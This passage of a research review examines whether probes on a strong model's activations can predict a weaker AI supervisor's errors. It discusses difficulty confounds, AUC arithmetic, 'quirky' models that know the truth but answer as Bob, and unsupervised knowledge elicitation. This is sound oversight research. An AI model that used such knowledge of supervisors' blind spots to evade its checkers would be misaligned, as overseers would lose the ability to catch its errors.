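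Such a probe may be possible. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict both difficulties from the activations of two Qwen models. They left one type of question out of training at a time and tested the probes on it. The squared error, averaged over the two difficulties, was 3.29 for the smaller model and 2.72 for the larger one. The error was 4.00 for a baseline that used only the type of question, and 3.81 for one that used surface features of the planning problem, such as the number of possible actions.

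Question type is a weak baseline because the test questions always belonged to a type absent from training, so a type label could not help. The baseline's error (3.99) was close to that of a probe trained on shuffled difficulties (4.24). The surface features are a better comparison. When the researchers removed from the larger model's activations everything that these features could linearly predict, the probe's error rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Much of the probe's advantage therefore overlapped with the surface features. The results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer by its error on the held-out types.

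### Solving and checking

All these measures concern solving, whereas a supervisor has to check an answer that someone else has written. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the two by having 15 language models write solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, and having the same 15 judge them. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, using 64 attempts per model, then measured how often each checker accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

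Checkers accepted right answers more often on easier problems, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. This seems to be because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems they are more likely to make a mistake in their own solution and then reject a right answer. A language model that reviewed the checkers' reasoning found such a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems.

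Whether a checker caught a wrong answer depended heavily on which model wrote it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder problems do not explain the drop. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, while stronger models' mistakes tended to occur within consistent arguments. An experiment that varies the answer to a fixed question therefore does not control for how hard the answer is to check.

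These results also suggest an explanation for a high AUC that has nothing to do with the supervisor's particular limits. Suppose a student gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Its supervisor accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, so it wrongly fails 40 answers and wrongly passes 166. Of its 206 errors, 80.6% are on wrong answers, compared with 4.3% of its 794 correct verdicts. A score that detects only whether the student's answer is wrong would then predict the supervisor's errors with

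AUC = ½ + ½ × (0.806 − 0.043) = 0.88

Students may well have such a signal, since Yuan and colleagues could detect a model's errors from its activations. The remedy is to test the probe separately on wrong answers and on right answers. In each group, it must distinguish the answers the supervisor accepts from those the supervisor rejects.

The problem is most severe with supervisors that pass almost everything. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from three leading models of that year. Human experts spent more than 500 hours judging all 1,860 steps and marked 42% as wrong. The researchers then tested 29 AI checkers. The weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct, so the steps they misjudged were almost exactly the steps that were wrong. For a supervisor like this, a probe for the supervisor's errors and a probe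 for the student's own errors would have almost the same training labels, and no analysis could separate them.

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models check its own steps. The share of steps a model judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. The two shares would have been equal if the model had passed every step, so the models caught some of their own mistakes. This supports the view that checking is easier than solving, but the grading may exaggerate the difference because the experts also marked any step that followed from an earlier mistake as wrong. A model could therefore earn credit for many steps by finding one error.

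### Which difficulty to hold fixed

An experimenter who wants to hold difficulty fixed has to choose a measure of it. One option is how often people answer a question wrongly. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. For 339 of them, a public broadcaster's education service had published the share of examinees who answered wrongly, based on yearly cohorts of hundreds of thousands. These error rates existed before anyone ran a model on the questions, so they cannot reflect the weaknesses of the models under test.

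Park and colleagues contrast this with disagreement among models, meaning how much the models differ on whether they get a question right. They found that disagreement accounted for 77% to 79% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across questions, far more than human error rates did. But this result is largely circular, because both quantities come from the same answers. If a share p of the models get a question right, their average accuracy is p and their disagreement follows p(1 − p). When the researchers measured disagreement on answers given after long reasoning and accuracy on answers given without it, or the reverse, the figure fell to between 47% and 60%.

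The same circularity can enter a test of supervisors. If an experimenter defines an item's difficulty as the share of supervisors A and B who misjudge it, every item in the disagreement subset has a difficulty of one half, so the measure can't explain any differences between those items. With a larger panel that includes A, the difficulty measure depends partly on A's own verdicts, so controlling for it will remove part of the effect being tested. Zhou and colleagues use a difficulty measure with a milder form of this problem, because the models whose solutions define it are also the checkers. They report that their main findings held with another estimate of difficulty that did not use the correct answers.

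Human error rates avoid the circularity but may miss much of what is hard for an AI supervisor. When GPT-5.1 answered without extended reasoning, its error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the human error rate. With extended reasoning, it rose by only 1.4 points. Some of the smaller rise is unavoidable, because the model solved 93% of the questions with extended reasoning, leaving few errors. Still, matching items on human difficulty would leave most of the variation in such a model's errors uncontrolled. The exam results also measure how well students solve questions under time pressure, which may be a poor guide to how well anyone checks a finished answer.

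For an AI supervisor, the most relevant measure of difficulty is probably how often other AI checkers, excluding the supervisor, misjudge the same answer. But if those checkers share the supervisor's blind spots, perhaps because they learned from similar data, controlling for their errors will hide those blind spots and make the test too strict. Controlling for human difficulty instead is likely to make the test too lenient, so experimenters should report results with each control. If a supervisor-error probe still predicts the supervisor's errors after controlling for human difficulty, but not after controlling for the other checkers' errors, it is probably detecting what is hard for AI checkers in general.

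### What a supervisor-error probe must beat

A supervisor-error probe should be compared with a second predictor of the supervisor's errors that has all other useful information but nothing specific to that supervisor. Its inputs should include the words and length of the question and answer, the topic, whether the answer is right, other checkers' verdicts on the same answer, and difficulty for people where figures exist. The test topics should also appear in training, because otherwise topic labels would be as useless as the question types were in Huang and colleagues' baseline.

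The comparison should also include probes trained on the student's activations to predict difficulty, both for solvers and for other checkers. Without them, a supervisor-error probe could appear to add information only because the measured difficulties are noisy. If eight checkers judge an answer, the share who err is a rough estimate of how hard it is to check. The student's activations may contain a better estimate, which both the supervisor-error probe and a difficulty probe could use. If the student trains further, the experimenter should refit these probes, since Lugoloobi and Russell found that probes for model-based difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in some layers during reinforcement learning.

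The experimenter can then fit two models that predict the supervisor's errors, one from these measures of difficulty alone and one that adds the supervisor-error probe's score, and compare their AUCs on new items, separately for right and wrong answers. The increase in AUC from adding the score is the part of the probe's success that these measures of difficulty do not explain.

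## Probes that predict another model's errors

A supervisor-error probe uses one model's activations to predict another's mistakes. Results from similar probes built for other purposes suggest that this can work even if the first model has very little information about the second.

*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) uses an open-weight model's activations as it reads a question to predict whether each of 11 other models will answer correctly, with the aim of sending the question to the model most likely to get it right. With Qwen3.5-122B as the reader, the AUC ranged from 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. The reader was given only the question, so its activations were linked to Claude's mistakes only through the predictor's training labels. The questions came from ten benchmarks, so some of the AUC may come from recognising which benchmark a question belongs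 to. An experimenter should therefore expect a fairly high AUC for many pairs of student and supervisor, even if the two have had no contact.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, asked whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to each predict its own and the other's correctness on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they saw only the question, the two models did about equally well at predicting either model's correctness. When they also saw the answer, Qwen was better at predicting both, apparently because it knew more of the right answers.

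The researchers then fine-tuned one small model on the records of eight models, with a prompt that named the model that gave each answer. On average, the AUC of this generalized correctness model was 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record. Much of what predicts one model's errors therefore also predicts other models' errors. A probe for supervisor A might likewise improve with training on other supervisors' verdicts, even though those verdicts contain nothing specific to A.

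### The premium gap

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like this can hide what a model knows about itself. They had three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, answer three datasets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded each model's activations at the end of the question, before it answered, and trained linear probes to predict whether a particular model, the target, would answer correctly. A self-probe reads the target's own activations. An external probe learns from the same labels but reads the activations of a different model, the source. Then

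premium gap = AUC of the self-probe − AUC of the best external probe

with each AUC averaged over layers. On the full test sets there was hardly any gap. Gemma had a small one on factual questions, but its activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors, which suggests that they are more informative in general.

Ashuach and colleagues attribute the missing gap to agreement between the models. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. To see why this matters, take two models that each answer half of the questions correctly and agree on 80% of them. Suppose an external probe detects perfectly whether the source will err, and detects nothing else. The source errs on 80% of the questions that the target gets wrong and on 20% of those it gets right, so the probe predicts the target's errors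 with

AUC = ½ + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.80

The external probe does well without any information about the target. A self-probe with a modest signal about the target's own errors might do no better.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on the disagreement subset, where one of the two models is right and the other wrong. On this subset, the source errs exactly when the target is right, so in our example the external probe's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0. Training the probe on this subset as well as testing it there would reverse the sign of its weights and raise its AUC to 1. They avoided this by training on all the questions and using the disagreement subset only for testing.

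On factual questions, the gap was then statistically significant in all nine combinations of dataset and target. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%. The differences in AUC are smaller, so that figure seems to be the share of the possible improvement over the external probe that the self-probe achieves, (self − external) / (1 − external). The table gives the AUC differences from a version of the experiment with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as an additional source.

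| Target | Mintaka, all | Mintaka, disagreement | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |

The nine differences on disagreement subsets average 0.022, and seven are significant. We can calculate from the two ways of reporting the gap that even the self-probes had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these subsets, which is not much better than guessing.

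Mathematics showed no such gap. On the MATH disagreement subsets, the self-probes trailed the external probes by 0.004 to 0.011. On GSM1K, the external probes did better at most layers, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorized, whereas the structure of a mathematics problem is available to any model. The null result applies only before the model starts working on the problem. Yuan and colleagues' probes could partly distinguish a model's wrong attempts at a mathematics problem from its right ones, so a private signal may develop as the model reasons.

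The disagreement subset also makes external probes look worse than they are. If an external probe has picked up a signal about the source's own success, that signal predicts the opposite of the target's outcome on this subset. The premium gap is therefore evidence that the target, the source or both carry a signal about their own success, but it probably overstates the advantage of reading the target. Ashuach and colleagues reject the explanation that the gap arises simply because disagreements involve harder, borderline questions, since that should hurt all probes equally and the external probes were hurt more. But the reversed signal would also hurt external probes more.

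### The student as source and two supervisors as targets

To study supervision, we can reverse this design, making the strong student the source and two weak supervisors, A and B, the targets. Both supervisors judge the same answers. We record the student's activations at the end of each answer and use all the training items to fit one probe that predicts A's errors and another that predicts B's. On new items that exactly one supervisor misjudges, the difference between the two probes' scores, s_A − s_B, should tend to be higher when the error is A's.

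The student is not one of the supervisors who disagree, so selecting the answers they disagree on does not automatically reverse the student's signal about its own success. That signal can still mislead, because one supervisor passes each of these answers and the other fails it. A lenient supervisor will tend to err on wrong answers and a strict one on right answers.

Suppose the student gives 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones. A is lenient, passing 60% of the wrong answers and failing 5% of the right ones. B is strict, passing 20% of the wrong answers and failing 25% of the right ones. If their errors are independent within each group, the average counts are:

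| Student's answer | Only A errs | Only B errs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 96 | 16 |
| Right | 30 | 190 |
| Total | 126 | 206 |

A score that detects only whether the answer is wrong would identify the supervisor who erred with an AUC of ½ + ½ × (96/126 − 16/206) = 0.84. Testing wrong and right answers separately, as before, reduces its AUC to chance.

If the AUC is still clearly above 0.5, the student's activations contain information that distinguishes A's errors from B's. When the supervisors are matched as in the chemistry and law example, a single scale of difficulty could not explain this result, but the student recognising the topic could.

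Topic words alone may be enough for much of this error prediction. Ashuach and colleagues gave the models only the names and nouns from each question and trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, where the nouns are mostly things like savings accounts, the probes did no better than guessing.

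An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the probes mostly read what both supervisors find hard. It would be weaker evidence that the student lacks information about how the supervisors differ, because A and B may make too few separate errors, or the information may be at a different position in the text or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The test may also be too small. An 80% chance of detecting an AUC of 0.52 requires about 6,500 disagreement items, if the errors are split evenly between the supervisors. If the supervisors agree on 75% to 80% of items, the test would need roughly 26,000 to 33,000 items in all.

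A closer counterpart to the premium gap would compare the student with a control model of similar ability that neither supervisor has trained. If a probe identifies which supervisor erred as accurately from the control's activations as from the student's, the student's result is not evidence that it learned about A or B. If the probe does better on the student, the student may have learned something about the supervisors during training, or it may just represent the relevant topics more clearly after practising on them. Training the control on the same questions with correct labels would make the second explanation less likely.

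### Two models on one item

Another approach is to compare scores only between attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an AI agent that fixes software. The agent attempted two tasks ten times each and solved one task nine times and the other once. If we score every attempt by its task's failure rate, the AUC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task, all the attempts have the same score, so the AUC is 0.50.

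Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the general relation as

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within items) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between items)

where λ is the share of all pairs of one error and one correct case that come from the same item. A score that depends only on the item ties on every pair within an item, so its AUC within items is exactly 0.5. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. The pooled AUC was 0.849, but within problems it was 0.496. Other scores keep some of their value. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure of how strongly a model prefers its chosen words had an AUC of 0.799 overall and 0.583 within questions.

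If an experimenter pools the verdicts of two supervisors, λ will usually be tiny. In the chemistry and law example, only 188 of 137,500 pairs (0.14%) compare A and B on the same item. A probe could therefore fail completely to tell the supervisors apart, and its pooled AUC would hardly change.

*Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection* applies a within-item test to different models, each of which draws a box around the object that a phrase describes. The researchers trained a linear map to predict the box from the model's activations before the model writes the coordinates, using the model's own boxes rather than correct answers. Their error score, the residual, is high when the predicted and written boxes overlap little.

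The test compared pairs of models on items where one model was right and the other had drawn its box around the wrong object. Each model's scores were converted to percentiles among its own items. The model that erred had the higher percentile in 60.8% of 559 pairs, counting ties as half (95% interval 54.3% to 67.4%).

The paper's supplement argues that a score reflecting only the models' shared difficulty must yield 0.5. Both models face the same item, so they would tie at the same percentile. If the scores also contained random noise, each model would be equally likely to have the higher score, as long as the noise was unrelated to which model erred.

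The result covers only boxes around the wrong object, and the researchers label it exploratory. Its interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of images but not from refitting the linear map. On another set of items, the share was 0.637 across 406 pairs, with an interval from 0.551 to 0.722 that accounts for both. Much of the residual still seems to concern the item, because the average of the other five models' residuals improved other error scores by about as much as the model's own residual did.

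Holding the item fixed also changed how the methods ranked when errors of every type were counted. A probe trained on 2,000 correctness labels ranked second of twelve on ordinary AUC (0.834) but eighth on the within-item test (0.565). The residual rose from ninth (0.747) to third (0.599). Choosing a supervisor-error probe by its ordinary AUC could therefore favor the one that is better at detecting difficulty.

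The researchers also trained a probe on each model's activations to predict the other models' error scores, as a measure of difficulty. It scored 0.549 on the within-item test, with an interval from 0.500 to 0.599. This result may be due to chance, but a probe trained to measure difficulty can also pick up something about the model whose activations it reads.

This test does not directly apply to a student with two supervisors. In the vision-language experiment, each model has its own activations, so the score can change while the item stays the same. The student has one set of activations for each answer unless it is told which supervisor will judge, so only the probes' weights and constants would differ between the supervisors. A score above 0.5 would therefore again rule out shared difficulty as the explanation, but not topic recognition.

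### Adjusting for rated difficulty

Many experimenters adjust for difficulty statistically instead of comparing cases within an item. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, did this for language models' assessments of their own work. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks and rated their confidence, their effort and several other qualities from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve, rated how hard each question would be for a typical language model and, in a separate run, for a typical college graduate. For each model, the researchers fitted

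P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β₁ D_LLM + β₂ D_human + β₃ r)

where the two D terms are the difficulty ratings and r is one of the model's self-ratings. If β₃ differs from zero, the self-rating helps predict success beyond what the difficulty ratings can explain. The table shows averages over the twelve models on the easier of two sets of tasks. The gain in fit is the increase in McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure of how well the formula fits the data, from adding the self-rating.

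| Controls | Effort, β₃ | Effort, gain in fit | Confidence, β₃ | Confidence, gain in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length only | −0.748 | 0.097 | +0.585 | 0.061 |
| Difficulty for people | −0.406 | 0.0201 | +0.348 | 0.0184 |
| Difficulty for language models | −0.272 | 0.0078 | +0.243 | 0.0098 |
| Both difficulty ratings | −0.267 | 0.0075 | +0.250 | 0.0098 |

Controlling for both difficulty ratings reduced the gain in fit by 92% for effort and 84% for confidence, compared with controlling for prompt length. Most of the predictive value of these self-ratings therefore came from difficulty that another model could estimate from the question. On the harder tasks, confidence remained significant in only six of the twelve models after controlling for difficulty for language models.

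Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the remaining coefficients as preliminary evidence that the self-ratings reflect more than difficulty, although they acknowledge that one model's ratings may not capture true difficulty. This limitation matters because controlling for an imperfect measure of difficulty removes only part of difficulty's effect. Any other score that tracks difficulty can pick up the rest, a problem statisticians call residual confounding.

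A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Let an item's true difficulty D have a variance of 1, and let a supervisor's tendency to err equal D. The experimenter has a rating R, which is D plus noise of variance v, and a probe score S, which is D plus separate noise of variance 1. S contains nothing about the supervisor except how hard the item is. If we predict the tendency to err from R and S in a linear regression, the coefficient on S is

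β_S = 1 / (2 + 1/v)

Without a rating, the coefficient on S would be 0.50. A rating that correlates with true difficulty at 0.71 (v = 1) lowers it to 0.33, and one that correlates at 0.89 (v = 0.25) lowers it to 0.17. Only a perfect rating would bring it to zero. The second rating is about as precise as the difficulty estimates Cong and colleagues obtained from eight or nine graders, and it still leaves a third of the original coefficient.

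Collecting more items does not solve the problem. It makes the estimate of 0.17 more precise, so a probe that reads only difficulty will eventually have a statistically significant coefficient. Averaging several ratings helps if their errors are independent, in which case four ratings with v = 1 are as good as one with v = 0.25. Repeated ratings from the same model probably share many of their errors, so they would help less. Averaging would not help if the ratings measured how hard a question is to solve but the supervisor's errors depended on how hard the answer is to check.

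Adjusting for features of the question can also miss a real signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts from a model's activations whether its answer will be right, before the model states it. The activations added about 0.05 to the AUC of a baseline that included question features such as length and the depth of the proof required, but this gain was too uncertain to count as a clear result. In a comparison of 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the activations had an AUC of 0.740 (interval 0.636 to 0.831). A supervisor-error probe needs an even stricter comparison, between two supervisors' verdicts on the same answer, because two answers to one question can differ in how hard they are to check.

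## The same question or story with characters who know different things

The easiest way to write the prompts for a supervisor swap is to change a character's name, or one sentence about what a character saw. Several research groups have made such changes to separate what a model knows from what a character in the prompt believes. Their characters do not supervise anyone, so the results apply to supervisors only by analogy.

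### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. They wrote twelve sets of two-answer questions and fine-tuned eight base models on each set, which gave 96 "quirky" models. In each set, Bob's answers follow a fixed rule. Each question also has a difficulty score, and they called the quarter with the lowest scores easy and the quarter with the highest scores hard. The table shows five of the sets.

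| Questions | Bob's rule | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | Accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high | Larger numbers |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Says yes if the city has an eastern longitude | Smaller city |
| Is this city the regional capital? | Says yes if it is the region's largest city | Smaller city |
| Did this author write this book? | Says yes if the first name is right | Fewer reader ratings |
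| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Goes by whether the second contains a word like "not" | Smaller models predict the answer less well |

The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to predict whether she would call a claim true. A probe could do this by tracking either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, because the two coincide for Alice. They differ for Bob, so the researchers tested the probes on his prompts. They scored each probe by the share of the gap between two reference probes that it recovered, much as Burns and colleagues did for weak-to-strong training. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scores 0, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scores 1.

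The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The models therefore still represented the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one, though probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the right answer.

Probes trained on Bob's labels in his own prompts did not switch to the model's correct answers when the name changed to Alice. Mallen and colleagues take this as further evidence that each character's knowledge stays readable whoever is in the prompt. Some of the datasets allow a simpler explanation. Bob's answers about hemispheres depend only on longitude, which a model may well represent whenever a prompt names a city, so the probe could be reading a fact about the city. This explanation is less convincing for arithmetic,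 because a model has little reason to compute a sum with the wrong first digit unless Bob's labels taught it to. In that case the model did learn to represent Bob's wrong answers, but it links them to the sum rather than to Bob, since the probe still finds them when the prompt names Alice.

### A wrong rule and limited competence

Bob's errors depend on the question but not on its difficulty. He is right about Tokyo and São Paulo and wrong about Chicago and Sydney, so he has something like a blind spot for whole regions. But he is as wrong about Chicago as about a village nearby, and he rejects every correct sum, whether it is 2 + 3 = 5 or 4,512 + 3,877 = 8,389. A supervisor with limited competence would usually accept the first sum and sometimes misjudge the second. Alice also makes no mistakes by design, so there are no questions that she gets wrong and Bob gets right. A version in which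 Alice followed a different wrong rule would be a better model of two supervisors.

The design also exposes a problem for linear supervisor-error probes. Let t be 1 if a claim is true and r be 1 if Bob accepts it. Bob errs when the two differ, so

error = t + r − 2tr

Suppose the model represents t and r in separate directions and represents nothing else about Bob. A linear probe can then only compute a score of the form ut + vr. Bob's errors score u on true claims and v on false ones, while his correct verdicts score u + v and 0. Both pairs are centred on (u + v)/2, so if the four combinations are equally common, the AUC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of u and v, even though the model represents everything needed to predict Bob's errors. Fitting separate probes to true and false claims solves the problem, because Bob is wrong about a false claim exactly when r is 1.

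Mallen and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's activations along the probes' directions changed its answers. Directions computed as the difference between average activations for true and false claims had much more effect than those from logistic regression. However, the effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best, so the evidence that the models use these directions is weaker than the evidence that probes can read them.

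### Later versions of the design

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the probe transfer on Mamba 2.8B, a recurrent model, and on a transformer of similar size. In both models, probes trained on Alice's prompts still tracked the correct answers on Bob's prompts.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used the same design to train Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They wanted a detector fitted to Alice's prompts to flag Bob's as abnormal. In the original version, a detector could succeed just by detecting the name Alice, so they used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for those who answer like Bob. With one standard detector on Mistral, this change made detection harder, or no easier, on every task but one.

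Their results also show that a detector can respond to the character rather than to the character's mistakes. One detector on Llama had an AUC of 0.81 on questions where the two kinds of character give the same answer and 0.77 on questions where they differ. A detector of mistakes should have done much worse on the first group, so this one seems to have detected which kind of character was in the prompt. A probe in a supervisor swap might similarly detect only the judge's name.

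Llama and Mistral never learned Bob's rule for book authors, and Llama also never learned it for hemispheres. The models often learned the correct answers before they learned to answer differently for Bob. A student trained by a weak supervisor may likewise learn the task before it learns that supervisor's errors, so a probe applied early in training could miss those errors.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures the models already knew, such as Darwin. They compared false claims that the person would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, with false claims on matching topics that the person would have rejected. Since both kinds of claim are false, a truth probe should score them alike unless the persona affects the scores.

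The persona had a small effect. When a system prompt described the character, the truth probe's scores fell less for claims the character believed than for claims the character rejected, for all 15 personas tested on Llama. A supervisor swap is meant to reveal this pattern, in which the claims stay the same but the change in score depends on the type of claim. However, the believed claims still scored close to the other falsehoods. A separate probe that distinguished believed claims from rejected ones had a direction almost unrelated to truth (cosine −0.003). But that probe may not have detected anything about Darwin, because the aether is a well-known discarded theory whoever is speaking.

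The separation between truth and character weakened with more intensive training. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on a written constitution for each character and on introspective self-descriptions, the truth probe moved further towards the character's views. The model defended those views 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning on the character's answers. The quirky models showed a clean separation after light fine-tuning, which may not hold for a student that has trained for a long time under one supervisor.

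### When a search for knowledge finds an opinion

All the probes so far learned from labels. Contrast-consistent search is a method that tries to find a model's knowledge without any. It turns each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and trains a probe p to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. The hope was that few features of a model other than its knowledge would make both terms small.

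Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy this condition. For any feature h that is 0 or 1, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero, whether h is the truth, Alice's opinion or the presence of the letter q. The feature the method finds therefore depends on which one is most prominent in the activations.

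"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" describes an experiment with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and stated, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two standard clustering methods accurately recovered Alice's stated opinion but not the review's actual sentiment. When the prompt didn't mention Alice, the same methods classified the reviews well.

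Farquhar and colleagues point out that this probe, which appears to track what a character believes, may only detect whether two words match. The prompt contains Alice's verdict, "positive" or "negative", and the method then appends one of the same two words as the answer. A supervisor-error probe could have the same problem if the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict.

In a further experiment, the model had to classify texts by topic without being told Alice's opinion of the text. It first saw examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. The examples included an explanation that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer about companies. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights, and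 they did relatively well on other topics. The model can partly infer Alice's blind spot from her past answers, but the prompt also states it outright, so the experiment doesn't show that her answers alone would have been enough to reveal it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including some that learn from labels on easier tasks. They used pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to a random solution, and within 2 when they changed its tense. They suggest that a character's agreement is more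 salient to the model than these other features.

Unsupervised methods can also miss a feature that isn't salient to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on pairs of poems in which the preferred poem always mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. A supervisor's weakness in mirror-image chemistry is unlikely to be the most prominent feature of a chemistry answer, so unsupervised methods would probably miss it even if the student represented it. An experimenter therefore needs labels for where the supervisor errs.

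### What a character saw

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) changed only what a character knew. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a claim about which milk the pitcher contains, and trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B to predict whether the claim is true and whether Noor would believe it.

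Many heads encoded whether the claim was true. For what the protagonist believed, most heads gave accuracy no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. This second task has the same structure as predicting Bob's errors. Noor accepts "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she did not, so neither the claim nor the sentence about what she saw is informative by itself. A linear classifier that used only these two signals separately could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if they are equally common. The best heads therefore probably combine the two signals, although their margin over 75% is modest and choosing the best of many heads inflates the measured accuracy.

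Changing "sees" to "does not see" should therefore raise the score for one claim and lower it for the other. The same kind of reversal would reveal a representation of a supervisor.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They added ασθ to the output of each chosen head, where θ is a direction from a probe, σ is the usual spread of the activations along it and α sets the strength. The combined direction in the table comes from a probe that sorts claims into four classes, and it points towards "the protagonist believes this, and it is false". The table shows accuracy on questions about the protagonist's belief. The protagonist saw the change in true-belief stories but not in false-belief stories.

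| Model and direction added | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B, protagonist believes it | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, claim is false | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B, combined | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
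| DeepSeek-7B, combined | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

In Mistral, the combined direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 0.33 to 0.66, and random directions had no effect. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 0.95 to 0.85, partly because the model gave more answers that the grader could not use. The direction for the protagonist's belief alone did not help, although probes could read that belief from some attention heads.

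The last column is the most informative, because a model can only get both versions right by changing its answer when the protagonist's view changes. Mistral did this in 58% of stories after the intervention, up from 31%. DeepSeek did it in 38%, slightly less than with a random direction. We can calculate from the three columns that DeepSeek got exactly one version right in 61% of stories, up from 46%. A model that gives the same answer whatever the protagonist saw would get exactly one right. The intervention therefore seems to have improved belief tracking in Mistral, but it mostly pushed DeepSeek towards answers that differ from reality.

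### How models look up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models answer questions about what a character believes, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink. Its evidence, mostly from Llama-3-70B, suggests that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story, and stores the character's and container's labels alongside the drink. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink's label, then uses that label to retrieve the word for the drink. If the story states that one character can see the other, the model adds another label for that relation and uses it to look up information about the observed character.

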